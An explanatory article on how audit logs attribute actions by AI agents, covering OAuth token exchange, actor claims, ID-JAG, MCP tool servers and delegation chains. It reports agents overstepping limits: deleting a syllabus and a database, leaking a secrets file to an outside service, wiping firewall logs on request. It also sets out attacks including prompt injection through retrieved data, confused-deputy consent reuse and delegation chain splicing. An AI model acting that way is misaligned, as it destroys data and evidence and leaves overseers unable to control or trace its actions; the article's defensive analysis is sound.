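# Who Acted? Attributing AI Agents' Actions to Identities and Credentials in Audit Logs

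## How an audit log names who acted

An audit log records which account did what on a computer system, and when. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a chronological record of system activities, including both accesses to the system and operations on it. Cloud providers, code repositories and office software all keep such logs, and investigators consult them when data goes missing. Attribution means establishing which person, organisation or piece of software carried out a logged action. For a long time this seemed simple, because the account named in an entry belonged to an employee, and investigators could assume that the employee had carried out the action.

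AI agents make it harder to tell from an audit log who acted. An agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps in other systems, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making requests to web services. It very often uses access that belongs to a person, or to an account that several programs share, and the other systems then log that account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this an auditability gap, because the log often contains nothing to distinguish an agent's request on a user's behalf from a request the user made directly.

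### Accounts, credentials, tokens and sessions

An account is a system's record of one party that may use it, including a name and a set of permissions. Most accounts represent people, but a service account represents software. On Google Cloud, a service account has no password, nobody can sign in to it through a browser, and it belongs to a cloud project, whereas a person's account belongs to a staff directory.

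A credential is what a caller presents to get in, such as a password, cryptographic key, token, browser cookie or certificate. Engineers mostly use the word this way, but NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity limits it to the record that ties an identity to a password or key, and calls the password or key itself an authenticator.

A token is a string of characters that a system issues to stand in for a password. The usual scheme is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program access to their account at another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes the exchange. The program asks the account's owner for approval, takes that approval to an authorization server, gets an access token in return, and presents the token to the server that holds the data. The program never handles the owner's password, and the token can have a limited scope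 and a short life. The document covers bearer tokens, which the server accepts from anyone who holds them, without further proof.

A session is the period between logging in and logging out. The server checks the password once, at login, and then gives the browser a session secret, usually a cookie. The browser sends this secret with every later request to show that the request belongs to the same login. Anyone who copies the secret or takes over the browser can continue the session.

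### Authentication, authorization and attribution

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) describes a guard that checks each request for access to an object. The guard authenticates the caller, answering the question "Who said that?", and authorizes the request by determining who may do which operations on the object. It also records its decisions in an audit log so that people can later work out what happened and why. The identity the guard assigns to the caller is called the principal. Lampson notes that principals are usually people but may also be groups, machines or programs.

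Someone attributes an action after the authentication check, using the audit log, and concludes more than the check established. In NIST's definition of authentication, a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator to demonstrate that they are the person the account belongs to. The check itself establishes possession, and the reader of the log infers that the possessor is the right person. That inference is fairly good as long as people don't share their passwords.

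The rules for audit logs have long relied on this inference. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks that an audit record establish what type of event occurred, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects, objects or entities involved. A user or process identifier can supply the identity, so an entry can meet these requirements while identifying the actor only by an account name. An older US requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Audit Record Content*, went further: organisations had to be able to trace actions uniquely to individual users, so as to hold them accountable. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, part of the rules by which the US government vets cloud services, calls for "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. Because of the parenthesis, evidence that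 fits an employee and the employee's software equally well would seem to be enough.

### One deletion, three entries

In an invented example, an engineer named Ana asks a coding agent to remove unused storage from one of her company's cloud projects. The agent lists the buckets (containers for files in cloud storage), finds one that nobody has written to for weeks, assumes it is abandoned, and deletes it. But the billing team's software reads from that bucket at the end of every month.

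The agent could have had its access in any of three ways. Ana could have granted it a token through OAuth. It could have run under a service account that the company's build tools share. Or it could have worked in Ana's own logged-in session, driving the browser in which she signed in that morning. A simplified log, with roughly the contents that the Canadian list requires, would look like this:

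| Agent's access | Time | Event | Where | Outcome | Source | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token from Ana | 14:02:11 | delete bucket | billing/reports | success | 203.0.113.24 | ana@example.com |
| Shared service account | 14:02:11 | delete bucket | billing/reports | success | 192.0.2.17 | build-tools@example.com |
| Ana's session | 14:02:11 | delete bucket | billing/reports | success | 198.51.100.7 | ana@example.com |

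In every row, the credential was valid and the account had permission to delete buckets, so nothing in the log looks wrong.

When the agent uses the token Ana granted, the log entry doesn't show that a program sent the request. Ana approved the agent's access once, perhaps weeks earlier, and the agent could then use the token at any time until it expired. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) slightly overstates the problem when it maintains that an agent's action with a person's credential is indistinguishable from the person's own in every downstream log. The source address in the table belongs to the machine running the agent, so an investigator who knows Ana's usual address might notice the difference, unless the agent runs on her laptop. Some systems also keep the identifier of the client program that obtained the token. But *The Identity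 Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments*, a post by the security vendor CrowdStrike, points out that this identifier shows the kind of agent, not which running instance made the request. The next section covers what else a token can carry.

The service account's entry has the opposite defect. A reader can guess that software acted but can't tell which software, or that Ana was involved. Google Cloud warns that its audit logs record the name of the service account but not the application that used it, so when several applications share an account, it may be impossible to trace activity to the right one. Companies can end up with this arrangement without choosing it. Some Google services create a default service account that can read and modify everything in the project unless the customer has turned off the automatic grant, and a new virtual machine may use that account if nobody specifies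 another. An agent on such a machine could delete the billing bucket even though nobody in particular had granted it permission. Google advises creating a separate service account for each application, which would identify the agent but still not connect its actions to Ana.

Oswal and Cadeddu consider lending an agent a human's credentials worse than giving it a service account, and the table supports this view. The service account's entry is visibly incomplete, but an entry under Ana's name looks complete and leads the reader to attribute the agent's action to her.

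The log shows least about who acted when the agent uses Ana's logged-in session. The agent needed no new credential, so there is no separate token with its own expiry date or narrower scope. Its requests and Ana's own clicks arrive under the same session secret from the same laptop. An investigator who checks the address, the device and the morning's login will find that all three are genuine and point to Ana.

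How much this matters depends on what Ana was doing. CrowdStrike distinguishes agents that a user works with interactively, agents that finish a task after the user has gone, agents that automated workflows start, and agents that other agents call. It considers the interactive case only slightly different from a person using a browser. That seems right if Ana was watching and approving each step, but it is wrong if she started the agent and left for lunch. The log entry is the same in both cases. NIST uses "reauthentication" to mean confirming during a long session that the user is still present and still intends to be logged in. But reauthenticating every few hours doesn't show who sent a particular request in between.

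### Four premises between the entry and the person

Suppose that Ana's manager reads the top row of the table and concludes that Ana deleted the bucket. The conclusion needs four premises, which the later sections test one by one against real systems:

1. The record is true.
2. The credential belongs to an account that this one person alone holds.
3. That person, and nobody else, was using the credential at the time.
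4. That person decided on the action.

All four premises could fail before there were agents. Colleagues shared logins, thieves stole passwords, and a malicious web page could make a visitor's browser send a request to a bank where the visitor was still logged in. In most of these cases, somebody had attacked the system or broken a rule. With an agent, the account holder deliberately sets up the failure for convenience. Agents also separate premises that were usually true together. Someone who typed a command to delete a bucket had almost always both used the credential and decided on the deletion. If Ana had told the agent to delete the billing bucket by name, premise 3 would be false and premise 4 true, and few people would hesitate to call the deletion hers.

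Audit logs can be inaccurate or incomplete because organisations choose which events to log, storage fills up or software breaks. Agents add other problems. Oswal and Cadeddu describe setups in which an agent framework forwards the caller's identity in a message header and the receiving system trusts it, so the agent in effect chooses its own principal. They also observe that a refused agent tends to retry, where a person would read the error and stop, and that it can fill a table that stores a row for each attempt. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists overwriting the oldest records among the possible responses to a full log, so a looping agent could cause earlier evidence to be overwritten. A log that the agent's operator writes, stores and displays is also evidence about that operator, so it is good enough for debugging but much less so for settling a dispute. Oswal and Cadeddu,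 who are piloting a commercial product for governing agents, propose a ledger of signed entries, each linked to the ones before it. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the ledger, and that only someone with an earlier copy would have evidence of the change.

Premise 2, that only one person holds the account, is false for a shared service account. In the Canadian guidance, recording the individual identities behind a group account is optional. An agent that serves a whole team has the same problem even if it has its own account, because everyone's requests are logged under one name.

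Attributing a log entry to a credential's owner assumes that only the owner uses the credential. A granted token breaks that assumption by design, because Ana granted it so that something other than Ana could use it. The agent may not be the only other user, since Google Cloud notes that an application can pass an access token to another application, which can then use it in the same way. Agents can also spread credentials that nobody meant them to have. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from the security firm NordLayer in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and logins for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant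 read the whole file each time and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Even if nobody misused those passwords, every later log entry under one of them could be disputed on the grounds that somebody else had it.

The agent may even use the wrong person's login. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents with a shared memory of logins, here from 99 users of AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. For each task, a search adds the best-matching notes from memory to the agent's prompt, and these may include an account that isn't the requester's. The agent should use a stored login only if it belongs to the requester, and otherwise fetch the requester's own. The study measures how often the agent is shown the wrong login, how it then behaves and whether anything in the account changes, and multiplies the three rates to get a rate of harm. In the harmful case, the app's log would contain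 the name of a user who had asked for nothing. The study observes that the agent usually knows whom it is serving when it saves a login, so whether to include the owner's name in the memory text is a design choice.

Premise 4 is the hardest to check from a log. Ana decided that unused storage should be deleted, and the agent mistakenly treated this bucket as unused. Whether her decision covered the deletion depends on her instruction, which the storage service never received. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar real case. William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox. A log that identified only his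 account would presumably have attributed the deletion to him. The same article mentions a Claude agent that ran into an obstacle in April and deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

In those cases, at least, nobody else was directing the agent. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to record everything an agent does under one grant of authority. It notes that a malicious document or instructions hidden in retrieved data can lead an agent to make calls its user never intended. Lampson had already listed bad instructions to "good but gullible programs" among the basic threats to a computer system. The proposed record would correctly tie those calls to the user's grant, whether or not the user intended them. A log could therefore answer the first three questions correctly, down to the particular agent, and leave the fourth unanswered.

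Understanding the decision requires evidence about the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can connect to a task that a human authorized. *SARC* (2026), which proposes building governance into the architecture of agent systems, would have the record of a run list separately who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. It warns against summaries such as "the agent decided" because they hide whether a person delegated the decision or the software reached it by itself. In Ana's case, the evidence would be her original request and the agent's record of how it came to treat the billing bucket as unused.

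## Subject and actor: naming the person and the agent in one token

Premise 3, that only Ana was using the credential, is false when her agent deletes the billing bucket with a token she granted it. If the token named both Ana and the agent, the storage service could log both.

Standards writers call these two parties the subject and the actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) defines the subject as the principal whose authorization a request exercises, and the actor as the party making the request. Ana is the subject of the deletion because the storage service allowed it based on her permissions. The agent is the actor because it sent the request. When Ana deletes a bucket by hand, she is both. Neither definition depends on who wanted the bucket deleted, so the definitions bear on premise 3 but don't settle premise 4.

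### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 8693, is the main standard for naming both the person and the agent in one token. It extends OAuth so that a program can exchange one token for another at an authorization server. In one common use, unrelated to AI, a web server receives a user's request and has to call a second server to answer it. The standard offers two ways to represent that call to the second server.

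Under impersonation, the second server can't tell the acting party from the user within the rights that the token covers. The authorization server has approved this arrangement and can limit the token to certain operations, a short period or a single use. Under delegation, the acting party (A) keeps its own identity, separate from the user (B), and everybody understands that "any actions taken are being taken by A representing B". Neither term applies when a party uses its own rights for its own purposes.

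Jones and colleagues add that some parts of the identity system may have information about an impersonation, although the standard doesn't require it. So evidence against premise 3 may exist outside the storage service's log. For example, the authorization server might have recorded that a program requested a token in Ana's name at 14:01, but RFC 8693 doesn't require an identifier linking this record to the deletion. The investigator may have only the times and the account name to match them, which helps little if Ana and the agent were both busy that afternoon.

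### One exchange, step by step

Suppose that Ana's company runs an authorization server that supports delegation, and that the agent has a credential of its own under the name "cleanup-agent" (a later section covers how an agent gets one). Ana has logged in, and the agent holds a token that represents her. Both tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed sets of named statements, or claims. Ana's, once decoded, looks like this:

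```json
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "example-login",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "storage.read storage.delete",
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "may_act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
}
```

Here "iss" is the issuer, "aud" is the audience (the system that should accept the token), and "sub" is the subject. The scope limits what the token can be used for, and "exp" is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The agent's own token has the same issuer and audience, but its subject is "cleanup-agent".

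The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server in one request:

| Field | Value | In the standard |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | a fixed value for token exchange | required |
| subject_token | Ana's token | required |
| subject_token_type | JWT | required |
| actor_token | the agent's own token | optional |
| actor_token_type | JWT | required with an actor token |
| audience | storage-service | optional |
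| scope | storage.read storage.delete | optional |

The server then normally authenticates the program making the request, though the standard leaves this to each deployment. Jones and colleagues warn that without this step, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. The server must validate Ana's token, and the agent's too if the request includes one. For a JWT, this would mean checking the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. Next, the server applies the company's policy on whether this agent may act for Ana at the storage service. If a token is invalid or unacceptable under that policy, the server returns an "invalid_request" error. If it won't issue tokens for that service, the error is "invalid_target".

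If everything passes, the server issues a new token:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "storage-service",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "storage.read storage.delete",
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
}
```

The server copied the subject from Ana's token and filled in the actor claim, "act", with the subject of the agent's token. If the agent had left out its own token, the new token could have been the same but without "act", and the agent would have been impersonating Ana. An impersonation request is also easier to write because it has two fewer fields. Even when a request includes both tokens, the standard lets the server decide whether to name both parties in the new one.

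Unlike "act", the "may_act" claim in Ana's original token identifies a party that is eligible to act for her. The server can consult it when deciding whether to allow the exchange. A logged copy of Ana's token would therefore show that the agent could have acted for her, but not whether it did. Under RFC 8693, the claim can also support a request for impersonation, so adding "may_act" to employees' tokens doesn't ensure that agents will be visible in the logs afterwards.

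### Why a client identifier doesn't name the agent

Tokens often include a client identifier, called "client_id" or "azp" (short for "authorized party"). RFC 8693 defines "client_id" as the identifier of the OAuth client that requested the token. This client is a registration that a developer or administrator typically creates once, when enrolling an application with the authorization server, so its identifier does not necessarily name the actor.

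Suppose the vendor of Ana's coding tool has registered it once for all customers. Ana can delete a bucket by clicking on it in the tool's file browser, and the tool's agent can delete buckets by itself. Tokens for both would have the same client identifier. McGuinness gives other cases in which the inference fails: one registration may serve several agents, requests may pass through intermediate services, and tokens may cross from one organisation to another. In a token exchange, the client is the party that requests the exchange, which may be an intermediate server that neither Ana nor the agent's developer has heard of.

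In an earlier version of the draft, from March 2026, McGuinness is more generous to the practice, accepting that simple deployments often treat the client as the actor because it obtained or presented the token. But McGuinness calls this an assumption about the deployment rather than a rule of the protocol. That seems fair. If a company registers a separate application for an agent and uses it for nothing else, the client identifier is good evidence that the agent obtained the token. But an outside reader of the log can't see whether the company set things up this way.

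### The draft actor profile

RFC 8693 leaves a good deal open about what goes into "act". The draft profile tightens this by requiring two fields and recommending a third:

```json
"act": {
  "iss": "example-agents",
  "sub": "cleanup-agent",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

The inner "iss" shows whose list of names "cleanup-agent" belongs to, since two companies could each have an agent with that name. It can differ from the token's issuer. The third field classifies the actor, with values such as "service" and "ai_agent". If it is missing, the receiving service must not assume a type, and a service whose rules vary by type should apply the stricter rule for unknown types. An investigator whose log stored this field could search for every deletion by an AI agent without knowing the agents' names.

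McGuinness also specifies when a token must contain "act". The server needs one of three grounds for concluding that somebody other than the subject is acting: it has validated an actor token, the incoming token already contained "act" and came from a trusted issuer, or it has independent grounds, such as a consent record, a grant registered in advance or a "may_act" claim. Without any of these, it must omit the claim. A difference between the client identifier and the subject is not a ground, because ordinary OAuth tokens also have that difference.

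If a trusted server included "act" in the token, it had concluded that a separate party was acting. A missing "act" is only weak evidence that Ana sent the request herself, because the agent may have presented her token and nothing else, leaving the server no grounds to conclude that a separate party was involved.

The profile covers how tokens represent an actor and leaves each organisation to decide which agents may act for whom. The version of 30 April 2026 is an early, individual draft with no IETF working group behind it, and it expires on 1 November unless McGuinness renews it.

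### ID-JAG: the same problem between companies

So far, Ana's company has controlled both the authorization server and the storage. Suppose the agent also wants to search the company's chat messages, which another firm hosts, to find out whether anybody still uses the bucket. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe a way to arrange this through the identity provider, the central login service that both applications already trust. With ordinary OAuth, the two applications connect directly and the identity provider doesn't see it. With their grant, ID-JAG for short, the steps are as follows:

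1. Ana logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, which gives the application a signed record of her login.
2. The application exchanges this record at the identity provider, using RFC 8693, for an ID-JAG addressed to the chat firm's authorization server.
3. The application presents the ID-JAG to that server and gets an access token.
4. The application uses the access token to read the messages.

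Ana doesn't have to approve anything at the chat firm, because her company's administrators set the policy at the identity provider. The chat firm still decides whether to honour the grant and can narrow it.

An ID-JAG must include the user, the client identifier, the issuer, the audience, two timestamps and a unique identifier, "jti". The actor claim is optional. An application may send an actor token in step 2, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to later profiles to decide how to handle that token and whether the resulting grant should name the actor. McGuinness presents the actor profile as one of these. Parecki and colleagues have reason to be cautious, because an application could pair Ana's genuine token with one belonging to an unrelated or less trusted agent and obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. They also require the chat firm to check that the application presenting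 the grant matches the client identifier in it, but they point out that this check doesn't identify an actor.

As it stands, ID-JAG improves the record mostly at the identity provider. Parecki (2025) advertised it as giving IT administrators better visibility and control over connections between applications. The chat firm's log gets a reliable reference to the user, though perhaps not a readable one. In the draft's example, the subject is "U019488227". The same employee may have different identifiers at different applications, and the identity provider tracks which belong together. The draft recommends including the user's email address or the chat firm's own identifier for the account.

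The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the ID-JAG draft in September 2025. The fourth revision, dated 21 May 2026, is still a working document and expires on 22 November. ID-JAG is a specialised version of identity chaining, a broader specification that is further along. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports that the IETF's steering group approved identity chaining this summer, which puts it on the way to becoming a Proposed Standard, the status RFC 8693 already has.

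### From the token to the log

The storage service's log can name both Ana and the agent only if the authorization server adds the "act" claim to the token, the storage service reads the claim, and its logging code stores it. The entry would then have ana@example.com as the subject and cleanup-agent as the actor.

RFC 8693 leaves the first step to the server's discretion. For the second, it requires services that apply access rules to consider only the token's main claims and the current actor, and to treat any earlier actors nested inside as informational only. (The next section covers these chains and how far to trust them.) But a service whose rules concern only the subject can ignore "act" and still grant the request. The standard sets no requirement for the third step. With ID-JAG, the agent's name can be lost at one more point, because the chat firm's server replaces the grant with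 its own access token and would have to copy the claim across.

If any of these steps fails, the entry again names only Ana. A reader can't tell which step failed, or whether she deleted the bucket herself.

Published information about products mostly concerns the underlying route that carries Ana's identity. The IETF's record for identity chaining lists implementations by Keycloak, an open-source login server, and by the login vendors Ping Identity and Okta. WorkOS, which sells login features to software companies, reports that Okta includes its version for agents in every core single sign-on plan. Okta says it has more than 20,000 customers. WorkOS adds that applications such as Slack, Notion and Asana must also accept the grant and issue an access token from it. So widely used products support this route or have good commercial reasons to. Since the actor claim is optional on the route,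 this support doesn't establish that any of them adds, reads or logs the claim.

A company can check this on its own systems with a small test. Ana deletes one empty bucket by hand and has the agent delete another, and somebody compares the two log entries. If only the times and bucket names differ, the log can't support premise 3. If the token is a JWT, decoding it will also show whether the issuer left out the claim or the service dropped it.

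None of this helps when the agent works in Ana's logged-in browser session, where it has no token of its own. Even a complete entry can name the wrong program if the token is a bearer token. The claim identifies the party the server issued the token for, so another program with a copy of the token would appear in the log as cleanup-agent. This raises premise 3 again, now about the agent's credential. Both 2026 drafts allow for tokens tied to a cryptographic key through a claim named "cnf", so the caller must prove it holds the matching private key.

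### An agent that runs overnight

Suppose Ana starts the cleanup at 5 p.m. and goes home, and the agent deletes the bucket at 3:10 a.m. She is still the subject because the agent is using her rights, and the definition doesn't require her to be present. The subject field "ana@example.com" is accurate, but it would mislead a reader who takes it to mean that she was at the keyboard. An actor field naming the agent would prevent that.

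Ana's original tokens may well have expired by then. The agent could continue with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program trades for new tokens without the user. Under RFC 8693, a server typically doesn't issue a refresh token when it exchanges one temporary credential for another, but it may do so if the program needs access after the user's session has ended. Parecki and colleagues advise the chat firm's server not to issue refresh tokens. The agent's application then has to get a new grant from the identity provider, and it may use the refresh token from Ana's login if the provider accepts that. The provider should check Ana's current details and the current policy before issuing the grant, so if she had lost her access that evening, the agent could lose its access too.

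The identity provider can also log each renewal. The number of renewals depends on the tokens' lifetimes. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token obtained with it lasts 24 hours, so the provider might log only one exchange for a whole night's work.

An ID-JAG may also include "auth_time", the time the user logged in. If Ana logged in at 9 a.m., the deletion came more than eighteen hours later, and an investigator could reasonably doubt she was there. A short gap is less informative, because people log in and then leave.

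### A person who approves each step

Suppose the agent stops before each deletion and waits for Ana to click "approve". She decides on every deletion, but the agent is still the actor because it sends the requests. The approval stays inside the agent's software, so the storage service receives the same token it would have received overnight. A log that names both parties would record approved and unapproved deletions identically. Ana could point to the actor field to disown a deletion she had approved a second earlier. In her case, the older kind of entry, with only her name, is closer to the truth about premise 4.

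If the agent only writes the command, and Ana pastes it into a terminal and runs it with her own credential, she is both subject and actor, and a server that follows the profile must leave out "act". This might feel much the same to Ana as having the agent run the command.

Two features of ID-JAG could together produce better evidence of approval, though the draft doesn't propose using them this way. A grant can contain structured details that list permitted actions and locations, so it could permit only the deletion of the billing/reports bucket. The identity provider can also refuse an exchange until the user logs in again, and the draft's example asks for a login no more than five seconds old. A grant for that bucket, with a login time just before the deletion, would be fairly strong evidence that Ana was present and took part. It wouldn't show that she had read the bucket's name, and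 someone who has to log in again for each of forty buckets will probably stop reading the names after the first few.

### Two copies of one agent

Ana might also run the agent in two windows, with one copy removing unused storage and the other tidying the reports folder. Both tokens name her as the subject and cleanup-agent as the actor. Premise 3 is false whichever copy deleted the bucket. But whether premise 4 is true depends on which copy did it, because the two had different instructions and only one set might cover the deletion.

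The actor profile identifies an actor by the pair of "iss" and "sub", but that pair could name a product, an installation or a single run. The company's simplest solution is to give each copy its own name. Otherwise, the unique identifier in an ID-JAG can help tell the copies apart if each obtains its own grants and the operator records which copy obtained which. But one copy may obtain several grants in a night, or both copies may use the same stored token. Because the identifier belongs to the grant, the chat firm would also have to record which access token it issued in return.

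Separate keys can also distinguish the copies. If each copy generates its own key pair, the identity provider can put a fingerprint of the public key into each grant. Neither copy can then use the other's grants, and the fingerprint distinguishes them in any log that includes it. But if both copies read the same key file on Ana's laptop, their fingerprints match.

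## Chains of delegation: what is lost when agents call other services

So far, Ana's agent has sent its requests straight to the storage service. Many agents instead work through a tool server, a program that offers operations such as "list buckets" or "delete bucket" and carries them out at another service. Agents and tool servers often connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent use any compatible tool server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. When an agent uses a tool server, the storage log can name the agent only if the tool server's request includes the agent's name.

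### One request, four possible entries

Suppose Ana asks for the cleanup, the agent asks the tool server to delete the billing bucket, and the tool server sends the request to the storage service. The storage service's log entry depends on which credential the tool server presents. The table assumes that the storage service logs everything in that credential.

| What the tool server presents | Account or subject | Actor | Missing from the entry |
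|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's token for Ana, unchanged | ana@example.com | cleanup-agent | the tool server |
| Its own service account | tool-server@example.com | none | Ana and the agent |
| A token that Ana granted to the tool server | ana@example.com | none, but the client identifier points to the tool server | the agent |
| A new token, after an exchange at each hop | ana@example.com | tool-server, with cleanup-agent as an earlier actor | nobody |

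When the tool server forwards the agent's token unchanged, the entry shows whose rights permitted the deletion but names the wrong sender. Suppose the agent asked to delete a bucket called "reports-old", but a bug in the tool server changed the name to "billing/reports". The log would attribute the deletion to the agent, and only the source address would suggest that another machine was involved. A token tied to the agent's private key would prevent this forwarding, because the tool server couldn't prove it held the key.

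Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "token passthrough" for when a server accepts a token without checking that it was meant for that server, then forwards it to the next service. This weakens the audit trail because the first server may not be able to read the token, so it can't tell its callers apart, and the next service's log may show a source and identity other than those of the server that forwarded the request. Someone with a stolen token could also copy data out through such a server.

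The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 forbids the practice. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to reject any token that isn't specifically intended for it. If the server then calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. An MCP server would reject the agent's token from the previous section because its audience was the storage service.

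This rule prevents only the case in the first row of the table. It doesn't require the separate token to name the agent, so a tool server can follow it and still leave the agent out of the storage log.

A service account is the easiest arrangement to build. The protocol's previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorization optional and called for local servers, which run on the user's machine, to take their credentials from the environment (the settings of the machine or process they run in). The log then records the owner of whatever key somebody put there. If the key is shared, premise 2 fails, as it did for the build tools' service account.

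If Ana has granted the tool server its own token, the log of the service it calls identifies her and, through the client identifier, the tool server. If she runs both a cleanup agent and a reporting agent through the tool server, only the tool server's log might show which one acted, and an investigator would have to match entries in the two logs by time.

### The confused deputy

The service account also creates a security problem. Suppose it can delete any bucket in the project, while Ana can delete only her own team's. If the tool server carries out every request without checking what the requester is allowed to do, Ana's agent can delete a bucket that Ana can't. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of a caller who lacks them. The storage service checks the tool server's permission, finds it sufficient, and logs an ordinary deletion.

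On 1 May 2026, security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK announced joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because each action happens under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

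Those logs may be accurate, since the agent did approve the payments with its own credential. But an ordinary log entry has no field for who requested an action, so a reader can wrongly assume that somebody in the company requested the payments.

In another of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, so Premise 1 fails for every event those logs contained, including events unrelated to the agent. The six agencies advise running agents where they can't write to logs.

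The agencies also warn that agents may start further tasks, create sub-agents and extend chains of delegation in ways their operators can't always see. When planning, retrieval and execution agents together produce a wrong payment, it is hard to tell which one caused the error because each has a limited role and the logs are fragmented. The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, a distinct identity with its own keys for each agent, and a ban on unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

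They recommend that agents and services authenticate each other with mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection present certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". This method doesn't ensure it. The certificates identify the two parties to each other while they are connected, but the connection doesn't leave a signed copy of the request that either party could later show to a third party, so an agent's operator could still dispute what the agent had asked for.

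In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the confused deputy problem can also arise from a user's earlier consent. Suppose Ana has approved a tool server at the storage service, and her browser keeps a cookie recording the approval. The tool server uses the same client identifier there for every program that calls it. An attacker who registers a program with the tool server and gets Ana to click a malicious link may be able to reuse her consent to reach her data without new approval. The storage log would contain her name and a client identifier that she had approved. MCP requires such servers to ask the user separately about each program.

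### Measurements of deployed tool servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found approximately 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55%, or about 3,200, exposed their tools without authentication. Some of these may offer only public information, so anonymous callers would do little harm. But if one of them holds a service account at a company's storage service, the delegation chain is broken from the start, because the tool server receives no credential identifying the caller.

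The researchers also examined 119 testable servers that used OAuth. Every one had at least one authentication flaw, and their reports to the people responsible led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The 119 may not be typical of all servers that use OAuth. Still, a server with such a flaw may accept the wrong party as Ana, which would make premise 3 false even if every later hop preserved its caller's name.

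Authentication figures don't measure how many servers identify the agent to the next service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, sets three conditions for an agent's consequential actions: each must be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. It concludes that few documented deployments reliably meet all three from end to end.

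### Nested actors

An exchange at each hop can preserve everybody's name. In the first exchange, the agent obtains a token addressed to the tool server, with Ana as the subject and cleanup-agent as the actor. The tool server then takes this token and its own to the authorization server, and asks for one addressed to the storage service. The result contains one "act" claim inside another:

```json
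{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "storage-service",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "storage.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "tool-server",
    "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the deepest is the earliest. A logging program that stores only the outermost "act" would therefore record tool-server and omit the agent.

Cleanup-agent is now an earlier actor, so under RFC 8693 its name is informational and can't affect access decisions. This fits what the authorization server checked in the second exchange, when it validated the tool server's own token but copied the agent's name from the incoming token. The storage service then receives a token with one signature over the whole of it, from the last server to issue it. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a companion draft to the actor profile in the previous section, points out that the recipient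 relies on that last issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. If the request has crossed several companies, the last issuer may never have dealt with the first agent.

The restriction can let an AI agent do something a service forbids. Suppose the storage service forbids deletions by AI agents, and an agent requests one through a tool server. The tool server is the current actor, so under RFC 8693 the service should ignore the agent behind it and allow the deletion. The restriction doesn't apply to an investigator who later reads the log, and who will probably want to use the agent's nested name.

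Even an accurate delegation chain can mislead a reader who counts the hops. Binula, a developer implementing RFC 8693, told the OAuth working group's mailing list that an actor appears twice, one copy nested inside the other, when it exchanges the same token twice, for instance to narrow its permissions for the next service. The RFC doesn't specify whether to keep or merge the duplicates, so one product could record two hops and another three for the same request.

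### A chain that never happened

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported a more serious problem to the working group in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. The authorization server checks the subject's token and the actor's token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. If a compromised intermediary presents two genuine tokens from unrelated tasks, the server may combine them into a new, properly signed token. That token could state that Ana's request had passed through an agent that had only worked for a colleague.

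Premise 1 then fails because the history in the log is false, even though the storage service copied the token correctly, every signature is valid, and the authorization server followed the standard. The rule about informational actors only partly limits the damage, because the falsely added agent can be the current actor, which services are allowed to rely on.

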